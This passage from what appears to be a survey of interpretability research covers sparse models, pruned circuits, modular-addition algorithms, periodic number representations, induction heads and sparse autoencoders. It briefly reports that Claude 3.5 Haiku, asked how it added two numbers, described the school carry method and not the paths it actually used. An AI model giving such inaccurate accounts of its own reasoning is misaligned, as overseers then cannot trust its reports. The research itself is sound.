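A more direct approach is to train a sparse model to match an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues placed "bridges" between the two before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. During training, they also ran hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and adjusted the sparse model and the bridges until the hybrids predicted the same tokens as the dense model.

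The researchers then changed one channel in the sparse model and translated the change for the dense model. The channel recorded whether a string had opened with a single or double quote. When they switched it from double to single, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. They also changed a channel that distinguishes lines ending in a colon, such as `while True:`, from other lines. The dense model became more likely to add a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker than in the first test.

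Researchers can use the bridges to find a direction in the dense model that has a predictable effect. This doesn't show that dense models learn the same circuits by themselves, because the researchers trained this sparse model to match the dense one. The two models could also store the type of quotation mark in corresponding places but calculate it differently.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied dense and sparse models without bridges. Their transformers had about 416 million parameters and learned to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. In the sparse models, they set between 25% and 90% of the weights to zero. For the dense model and the one with 75% zeros, they listed the ten most important groups of connections in each circuit, then divided the number of groups on both lists by the number on at least one. The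 average was 0.163, equivalent to sharing fewer than three of the ten groups. Random lists weighted by importance scored 0.155.

The agreement score for the important attention heads was only 0.028 when Sheng and Fu broke ties in importance at random. It had first come out much higher, at 0.666, because many heads were tied and the program always listed tied heads in the same order.

Even so, the models may use similar methods. In paired examples, both followed the same rough path from reading the proof to writing the answer, but with different components.

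Although 75% of their weights were zero, these models still had about 100 million nonzero weights, more than Gao and colleagues could reach while keeping their models interpretable. But the proofs followed a few fixed rules, and the weights were far less sparse than in Gao and colleagues' models, so this isn't evidence that the original method works at that scale on ordinary code or text.

### Can pruning create a circuit?

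In February 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme published a replication using models trained on simple stories. One task was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. Another was to continue sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". The last was to decide whether a sentence should end in a full stop or a question mark.

The replication mostly reproduced the main result. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on the two pronoun tasks, but on the punctuation task only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The replication measured circuit size by counting nodes, which avoids the advantage that counting edges gives to sparse models. The circuits also looked interpretable.

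The researcher then tested whether the pruned circuits matched what the full models did, and found several problems. The most striking came from a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit that followed it with more than 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes compared with about ten for the real pronoun task.

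Removing parts of a network can produce this kind of behaviour because many parts cancel each other out. Suppose one node adds 4 to the score of "is" after a male name and another subtracts 4. Together they have no effect, but without the second node, the model favours "is". A search over thousands of nodes can find many such nodes to remove. The full model does contain information about gender, and pruning can make this information affect an output that it never affects in the full model.

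Some nodes also had different roles after pruning. In one circuit for the punctuation task, a node separated questions from other sentences, but in the full model its activation didn't predict whether a sentence was a question. In a pronoun circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, whereas in the full model it focused on the name. The pruned version still worked because the nodes it kept were active almost only on names.

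The most practical problem was that circuits gave wrong predictions about new inputs. In the store task, the researcher pruned the model using only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit could then succeed by finding the first person's gender, or by finding the second person's and assuming the first was the opposite. The full model could not have relied on that assumption, because it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% when both names had the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of these produced circuits that relied only on the assumption and were almost always wrong when both names had the same gender.

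In an important departure from the original, the replication set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average, because this usually gave smaller circuits. The researcher later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though even the simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. Normalisation also helped the pruned circuits, because the last normalisation step amplified the remaining nodes when fewer were active. Keeping that step's scale fixed made the circuits much larger but improved their predictions on new sentences in only one of the two models tested.

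These findings show that a circuit can be small, accurate and readable without being the one the model uses. They also leave the 16-fold difference in doubt, since nobody has shown that it survives a stricter way of finding circuits. A stricter search could test each circuit against many different ablations of the other nodes, as VPD does. The findings don't show that sparse training fails to make networks more readable, as the researcher acknowledges. They also don't overturn the account of bracket counting, which correctly predicted errors in the full model.

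### Describing one weight at a time

Researchers can also avoid relying on pruned circuits by studying weights in the full model, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did for MLP weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters. One weight, for example, matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

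Each rule was tested by removing the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, then removing it only where the rule applied. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 100 units. If the first test raises the loss by only 10, the rule accounts for 90% of the effect. If the second raises it by 85, the rule accounts for 85%. The rule's score is the smaller of the two, 85%. To pass, a rule had to score at least 75% and apply to no more than half of all tokens.

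The paper's summary says that 12 to 31% of the weights in sparse models have a short description that passes. Its detailed results depend on how strict the test is:

| Model | Passes on new text | Passes reliably on ten further samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the replication | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from the replication | 9.0% | 1.5% |
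| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These figures exclude weights that are zero. The fairest comparison is between the replication's two models, which have the same design and training data. Weights with reliable descriptions were about six times as common in the sparse one. Part of the reason may be that each weight in a sparse model contributes more to the output, so removing it has a larger and more measurable effect. But the sparse models still did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size.

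The descriptions can reveal structure that a neuron's overall activation hides. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and different weights matter for numbers with one, two or three digits. Another weight, which helps to close strings, could not be described from the current token alone, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. Including the previous eight tokens in the rule raised its score from −0.98 to 0.83.

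However, most descriptions are rules about one or two tokens, and they specify only when a weight matters. The rule about "import" and "from" doesn't cover what the weight contributes then or how later layers use it. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. Some of these weights may have a simple role that a rule about nearby tokens can't express, such as responding to any mention of a person.

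### Making existing models sparser

Adding sparsity to a trained model may take less compute than training a sparse model from scratch. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of links that attention makes between tokens, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Ordinary attention gives every earlier token at least a little weight. They added a gate for each pair of tokens that could close the link completely, then continued training the model to use as few links as possible while keeping its loss at or below a target.

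GPT-2, the smaller model, kept 0.22% of its links, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. The researchers then looked for the parts that accounted for 90% of each model's preference for the right answer on several tasks. The sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links than the originals. On a task where GPT-2 had to copy a letter from earlier in the text, the sparse version needed nine heads, compared with 61 in the original.

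Draye and colleagues avoided training a sparse model from scratch, but their method reduces the number of places that information comes from and leaves the weight matrices dense. Continued training may also have changed how the model does a task, so a circuit in the sparse version doesn't necessarily explain the original.

Other researchers have rewritten the weight matrices of existing models as products of two sparse matrices, which gives them new units to use in circuits. They have tried this on models of up to 27 billion parameters and found smaller circuits than with transcoders of similar accuracy. Both approaches have been used on models far larger than the weight-sparse ones trained from scratch. But the published tests mostly cover short tasks with a known answer, such as picking the right name, and a compact circuit for one of these tasks leaves nearly all of a 7-billion-parameter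 model unexplained.

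## Does the way a small network adds numbers reappear in language models?

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed that a small transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, by turning each number into an angle and adding the angles. Researchers have explained few other neural networks as fully. Language models also add numbers, so researchers can check whether a network about 35,000 times as large uses the same method.

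### Addition by rotation

The network receives two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. It predicts the answer with the highest score.

On a 7-hour clock, the numbers 0 to 6 sit 51.4 degrees apart around a circle, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7 degrees. These angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees. That is the position of 2, the remainder when 5 + 4 is divided by 7.

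The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, so 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 becomes (−0.90, −0.43). Adding these pairs would not add the angles, but two trigonometric identities do the job:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 5 and 4, the cosine is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the sine is (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees.

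The network then compares this angle with every possible answer c. The score is cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7), where k is the frequency, or the number of full turns the angle makes as the numbers go once around the clock. The right answer always scores 1. With k = 1 its neighbours score 0.62, which is uncomfortably close, but adding the scores from a second frequency increases the lead from 0.38 to 1.60:

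| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

On a 113-hour clock, a single frequency is even less able to separate right answers from wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, though with k = 35 it scores −0.990. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Its score for each possible answer c was roughly a weighted sum of five terms, cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), one for each frequency k. Four more networks, trained from different random starts, each used three or four frequencies, mostly different ones.

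The identities require the network to multiply a value that depends on a by one that depends on b. An attention head can do this because it multiplies the information it moves by an attention weight. Two of the four heads computed such products, the other two mostly amplified the waves, and the MLP neurons completed the calculation.

### Evidence from weights and ablations

Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in the weights. A 113-hour clock allows 56 distinct frequencies. The table that converts numbers into activations used only six of them, and later layers made significant use of five. The weights from the MLP neurons to the answers consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Of the 512 neurons, 433 responded mainly to a single frequency.

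The waves in the weights might have been a by-product of some other method, so the researchers also ran ablations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. When they removed the ten patterns from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability. They also replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with short formulas made of sines and cosines, which raised the loss by only 3%, from a very low starting point, and did not change accuracy.

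This is unusually strong evidence. The researchers replaced parts of the network with the calculation they believed those parts performed, and the network still worked. They could also check all 12,769 possible sums, whereas nobody can check every possible input to a language model.

### Fifty-nine parameters for every example

The published dimensions are enough to count the network's parameters:

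| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Table for 113 numbers and the equals sign | 114 × 128 | 14,592 |
| Three positions | 3 × 128 | 384 |
| Four attention heads with four matrices each | 4 × 4 × 32 × 128 | 65,536 |
| Into the 512 MLP neurons, with biases | 512 × 128 + 512 | 66,048 |
| Out of the MLP neurons, with biases | 128 × 512 + 128 | 65,664 |
| Scores for 113 answers | 113 × 128 | 14,464 |
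| Total | | 226,688 |

The network is small but heavily overparameterised for its data. The training set contained 30% of the possible sums, or about 3,830, so the network had about 59 parameters per example. Memorising the answers to those sums takes roughly 26,000 bits. Storing that much would take between 7,000 and 33,000 parameters, based on the two estimates given earlier of 3.6 and 0.8 bits per parameter.

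The network memorised the training sums first. Within about 1,400 passes through the data, it got them right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes, a delayed improvement called grokking. The ablations showed that the rotation method had developed gradually since memorisation ended, and that the sudden improvement came as the network lost its memorised answers.

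Weight decay drove this change. It shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which favours solutions with small weights. A memorised table needs more weight for each additional example, while the rotation method needs the same amount for any number of sums. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how Varma and colleagues tested this explanation. They predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method loses it after further training on a smaller dataset, and their experiments confirmed it.

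Without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages complicated solutions), the same 227,000-parameter network never learned to add new numbers. The type of regularisation also affected how easy the network was to interpret. Nanda and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. At the lowest dropout rate, the networks got about 99.6% of new sums right but used eight or nine frequencies. The cosine formula explained only 71 to 74% of the variation in their scores, compared with 95% in the main network.

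Networks trained on at least 60% of the sums learned the general method straight away, while those trained on 20% or less hadn't learned it after 40,000 passes through the data. Small size made it practical to inspect every part of the network, but the network learned a clean algorithm only because the task has one and the training conditions favoured it.

### The clock and the pizza

Even on this task, small changes in design can produce a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They called the rotation method the "clock". When they made a network attend equally to both numbers, which stopped its heads from multiplying, it learned a different method that they called the "pizza".

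The pizza method starts from the same circle but uses the point halfway between the two numbers. On the 7-hour clock, the midpoint of 5 and 4 lies in the direction of 231.4 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 462.9 degrees, the position of 2 again. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on, in effect cutting the circle into slices. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily.

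The method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. Its score for answer c on a clock with p hours is

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The second factor is the clock method's score, and the first reduces it when a and b are far apart. On the 7-hour clock with k = 1, the right answer scores 0.90 for 5 + 4 but 0.22 for 6 + 3, although both sums equal 9. The clock method gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases.

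Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. In the network with equal attention, they isolated one circle and found that the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. That circle alone gave 33% accuracy, and three circles gave 91%. The full network reached 100% by combining several imperfect versions of the method.

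The researchers then varied the strength of attention and the width of the networks. Stronger attention favoured the clock, but wider networks needed more of it to learn the clock instead of the pizza. Capacity can therefore change which algorithm a network learns even when accuracy stays at 100%.

Many networks used neither method in a clean form. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. These percentages may understate how common periodic methods are, because the test for a circle was strict and Nanda and colleagues had found the rotation method in two-layer networks. Even so, the network most often used to illustrate a successful explanation seems to have been easier to explain than many similar networks.

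### Three accounts of how networks combine shuffles

Modular addition is one case of a more general problem, combining two elements of a group. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as turns of a clock hand or shuffles of a deck of cards. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to combine operations from several groups. In their main example, the network receives two shuffles of five cards and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 possible shuffles and 14,400 pairs.

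They proposed that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and chooses the answer that best matches the product. The rotation method is a special case, because a 2 × 2 matrix of sines and cosines describes a rotation. Their evidence resembled the evidence for modular addition. For example, two patterns predicted by the theory explained 84.8% of the variation in one network's scores, and replacing its neurons with the predicted matrix entries reduced the loss by 70%. Networks trained from different random starts used different sets of matrices, but the researchers concluded that they all used the same general algorithm.

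Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and disagreed. They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from a simple calculation with plus and minus signs, and they could not reproduce some of the earlier evidence. In their account, neurons respond to where individual cards end up.

One such neuron might test whether the card that starts in position 1 finishes in position 5. The network gives the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron's total is the value of the position the first shuffle moves the card to, minus the value of the position from which the second shuffle moves a card to position 5. If the first shuffle moves the card to position 2 and the second moves the card in position 2 to position 5, the total is 2 − 2 = 0, and the card finishes in position 5. If the second shuffle instead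 moves the card in position 4 to position 5, the total is 2 + 2 = 4, so the neuron is active, which rules out position 5. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting and finishing positions, identify the combined shuffle.

ReLU turns a negative total into zero, which makes it look like a match, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. Stander and colleagues reasoned that a single neuron using an absolute value would replace both. When they replaced ReLU with absolute values in trained networks, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell to almost zero. The matrix account does not predict this result.

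Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts described real properties of the neurons but left out how the neurons work together. They combined the two and added the missing structure. Their account also explains why, in the original results, networks learned one kind of matrix much more often than another of the same size. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common kind and at least 100 for the rarer kind.

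Researchers tested the accounts by trying to turn each one into a proof of a network's accuracy. The proof starts with an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. If the right answer's lead in the idealised network is greater than the largest possible difference between the two networks, the real network must also give the right answer. A good explanation should make the proof quicker than trying every input.

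Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-card problem. For 45 of them, proofs based on the new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy. These proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. For about half the networks the proofs guaranteed nothing, and many of those networks did not fit the explanation. Proofs based on Stander and colleagues' account guaranteed nothing for any network, though Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the way they translated that account into proofs may have been too pessimistic.

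They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have worked as that account described, and the effects were in the same direction as before. An explanation can therefore pass several well-designed ablations and still be incomplete, even for a one-layer network whose task mathematicians understand completely.

### Periodic numbers in language models

Language models also represent numbers with waves. Zhou and colleagues (2024) reported that the tables that convert number tokens into activations contain strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. These periods suit the decimal system. A wave of period 2 distinguishes odd from even numbers, and one of period 10 tracks the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) described numbers in several mid-sized models as points on a helix, which circles like the toy network's numbers but also rises as the numbers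 get larger. They proposed that these models add by a version of the clock method.

Wave patterns alone are weak evidence that a system does arithmetic. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same three periods in every system they examined, from GPT-2 to Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and also in older word-embedding tables and simple counts of how often each number appears in text. The counts involve no calculation, and may be periodic because people write round numbers more often.

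Fu and colleagues therefore asked whether a simple classifier could recover a number's remainder from its representation. They trained several types of network, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85 for the remainder after division by 10, which is the number's last digit. An LSTM scored no better than chance, although its wave of period 10 was stronger than the transformer's.

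For example, suppose a model represents each whole number n below 1,000 by a single value, found by halving n, rounding down, multiplying by B, and adding 1 if n is odd. The values for odd numbers average 1 more than those for even numbers whatever B is, so the wave of period 2 is equally strong. If B is 0.001, the values for even numbers lie between 0 and 0.5 and those for odd numbers between 1 and 1.5, so a cut-off at 0.75 separates them. If B is 1, the two ranges overlap almost completely and no cut-off separates them.

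To find out where the usable structure comes from, the researchers replaced every number in the training text with a random one, preserving only how often each number appeared overall. The waves remained, but the transformer's score fell to chance. A model therefore needs to see numbers in meaningful contexts to learn usable remainders. In models trained on ordinary text, with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters, classifiers recovered the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

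### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary addition, and later converting 14 into February. This differs from what the toy network would lead us to expect. Language models also arrange months and weekdays in circles, so the model should have found the answer by rotating around a 12-month clock.

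The clearest evidence came from copying activations between prompts. The researchers found a small set of directions in layer 18 that carried the result of the calculation. When they copied the activations along these directions from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Sometimes it answered 114, perhaps because it doesn't need to represent hundreds for months. Across the month prompts, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. Copying in the other direction, from 6 + 8 into a question about months, made it answer February.

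The method also helped locate errors. Llama often got questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong. In 63% of tests on such questions, the copied activations still produced the correct sum (30 in the October example), so the model had added correctly but then failed to convert the total into a month.

Layer 18 has about 14,000 MLP neurons, and Feucht and colleagues identified 28 that accounted for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. When they kept the 28 and removed all the others in that layer, accuracy was still 86%. The neurons formed groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group indicated the answer's position on its own circle. For 18 + 4, the group with period 10 indicated a last digit of 2, while longer periods helped to distinguish 22 from 12 or 32. Removing just the two neurons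 with period 2 made the model more likely to give a neighbouring number that was odd when the correct answer was even, or the reverse.

Much of this resembles the toy network, where neurons also specialised in one frequency and several waves combined to single out the right answer. But the toy network's frequencies varied with its random starting weights, whereas Llama's periods follow the decimal system. The toy network found the remainder in one step, while Llama adds first and then converts the sum. Llama was surprisingly bad at explicit sums modulo 7, 12 and 24.

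Llama uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. A small model in *Assign and Add* (2026) similarly appears to use the same circuit to add two numbers whether they appear directly or as the values of variables. Reuse may help to explain why Llama has no separate 12-month clock, since a model trained on far more ordinary sums than questions about months can save capacity by converting months into numbers.

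The explanation of Llama is less complete than that of the toy network. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model turns 14 into February, and they probably missed some neurons with long periods. To steer the answers by changing the waves, they had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that other parts of the model also influence the result. They studied only one model and only questions that involve adding.

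### Several methods at once

Other researchers doubt that language models add by one general method. Nikankin and colleagues argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that the models use a "bag of heuristics". In this account, many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range or a number with a certain last digit, and raise the scores of the answers that fit. No single neuron adds the numbers, but more neurons raise the score of the right answer than of any other answer.

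This account and the one based on waves may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that is active for 4, 14 and 24 implements a rule about last digits, and it also has a period of 10. But the two accounts predict different behaviour on new cases. A collection of separate rules could have gaps where no rule applies, while a complete set of waves should work for every number in its range.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, uses two paths to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. The path for the last digit performs addition modulo 10, so it has something in common with the toy network. The toy network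 does not estimate size, however, because numbers on a clock have no size.

Much larger models therefore share the toy network's periodic representation of numbers and its use of several periods to sharpen an answer, but not its single, complete algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two models share an algorithm before anyone has described it, by comparing the activations of many altered versions of each. Such a test could show which small models are worth studying as stand-ins for a larger one. For arithmetic, researchers still have to examine each language model directly, using the toy network mainly as a guide to what kind of representation to look for.

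## Which other findings from small models hold in large ones, and why?

In small models, researchers first found induction heads (which continue patterns from earlier in a text), the features that sparse autoencoders find, and circuits for simple language tasks, among other things, and they have since looked for them in large models. These small models were also language models, so they had more in common with the large ones than a network that had learned only clock arithmetic.

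### Copying what came next last time

Anthropic researchers discovered induction heads in 2021, in transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. Suppose a text contains the random words "lamp seven fork blue" and later "lamp seven" again. The pattern suggests that "fork" comes next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how two heads in different layers produce this prediction:

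1. A head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position. The position of "fork" then also records that the token before it was "seven".
2. At the second "seven", the induction head in the later layer attends to positions whose record matches the current token. It finds "fork" and raises the score of "fork" as the next token.

The rule works for any words, even in combinations that never occurred in training. It needs two layers because the induction head uses the earlier head's output. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing some models so that a head could take the previous token into account directly, which made the earlier head unnecessary. One-layer models with this change could learn from context in a way that ordinary one-layer models could not.

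The researchers then proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. They studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. In all those with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, and in-context learning improved sharply in the same short period.

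The evidence for the proposal became weaker as the models grew. Olsson and colleagues rated it themselves:

| Claim | Small models without MLP layers | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

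The causal evidence comes from ablations of small attention-only models, which suggested that induction heads produced almost all of the models' in-context learning. The researchers had no ablations for their full-scale models, so they relied on timing and on examples, such as a head in the 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences and also matched words between English, French and German sentences. Timing is weaker evidence because many mechanisms need layers that work together. If a model first learns to combine its layers at a certain point in training, induction heads and other mechanisms could all appear then.

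### Removing induction heads from larger models

Researchers later used ablations to find a different mechanism behind few-shot learning, an important kind of in-context learning in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. After ten pairs such as "hot: cold", the model should complete "tall:" with "short". Literal copying can't produce this answer, because "short" hasn't appeared yet. Other researchers had found function-vector heads, whose output represents the task, in this case "give the opposite". Adding that output to a model's activations can make the model do the task without any examples.

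Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Some heads score fairly high on both measures, so when they removed induction heads they kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it much more. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind had a similar effect.

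The result was different for Olsson and colleagues' measure, which is how much a model benefits from a longer text. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this benefit more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. The original claim therefore holds up better for this benefit than for few-shot learning, which many readers took it to cover. Yin and Steinhardt also saw many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, but they never saw a head change in the other direction. They speculate that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, help models learn the more complex function-vector heads.

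*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same division of labour, with induction heads becoming more important further into a text. How a model was built mattered as well as its size, since models that gained layers during training, or used the same layers repeatedly, relied on induction heads more than an ordinary model did.

Larger models also seem to have more backups for their induction heads. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing the five strongest induction heads from each of several models eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the improvement in prediction when a random sequence appears a second time. The losses were smallest in GPT-2-large (3.6%) and GPT-2-medium (4.7%). Removing 184 heads from GPT-2-large, a quarter of its total, eliminated the improvement but also badly damaged the model's predictions on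 ordinary text. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing every induction head left models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters at chance on an artificial sequence task, while a 3-billion-parameter model still did better than chance.

Attention heads may not do the copying alone. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight small open models it covers. But in the smallest, Pythia-70M, removing the top induction head hurt copying less than removing the MLP block in the same layer. Researchers first explained the mechanism in models with no MLP blocks, where this effect could not appear.

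Some disagreements between ablation studies could be due to errors in the ablations. An attention layer calculates a separate output for each head before mixing these outputs with a matrix, so zeroing one head's share only makes sense before the mixing. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) compared a common but faulty method with one that ablates before the mixing, using a copying task in a model with 144 heads. The two sets of results were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

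### From 512 neurons to a commercial model

Sparse autoencoders began as a response to the superposition that Elhage and colleagues found in toy models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues looked for features stored in superposition in a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The autoencoder receives the list of 512 activations, x, and calculates an activation for each feature:

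fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

It then tries to rebuild the list from the features:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction that represents feature i, and training adjusts it along with all the other weights. The training loss is the squared error of the rebuilt list plus a penalty on the feature activations, which keeps most of them at zero. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations. They studied one with 4,096 features in detail and found its typical feature interpretable. They took no position on whether models are actually made of such features, but similar features appeared in different models, which suggested that they were more than a convenient description of one network.

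Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features. Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, and changing a feature's activation could steer the model's output.

This showed that the method transfers to a large model, where autoencoders can also find readable features, but not that Claude uses the same features as the one-layer transformer or combines them in the same way.

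In 2025, researchers began to test whether the features were useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in kinds of prompts not seen in training. Linear probes are weighted sums of a model's activations, fitted to labelled examples. The team decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues likewise matched the results of autoencoders with simpler methods on tasks such as finding poor-quality data.

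Peng, Movva and colleagues reply in *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, that these tests concern concepts researchers already know. Someone with labelled examples of harmful prompts can train a probe to detect harm directly. But a probe can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to label, and Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are most useful for discovering such concepts.

### Readable features in random networks

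Readable features may not even show that a network has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described a sample of features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to predict where the features were active. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

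One possible explanation is that random networks preserve structure that is already in the text. Even with random weights, a network gives each token a fairly consistent pattern of activations, and an autoencoder can learn a feature for that pattern. A description such as "active on the word 'river'" is then accurate and easy to check. Heap and colleagues found that the random networks' features mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The autoencoders therefore picked up something that training had added, which the usual score didn't measure.

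Bricken and colleagues had made a similar comparison with their one-layer transformer, and the score clearly separated trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues also found a gap in small models such as Pythia-70M, but it narrowed in larger ones, so the score was less informative for the models where researchers needed it most.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes randomising parts of the autoencoder rather than the network. Some versions kept the feature directions fixed at their random starting values. A milder version let training change them by a limited amount, and it reconstructed the activations as well as a standard, fully trained autoencoder. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

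### The same algorithm in different heads

Circuits give a more direct test of whether small and large models work alike. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They looked most closely at choosing a name, the task that Venkatesh also used, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit works in three steps:

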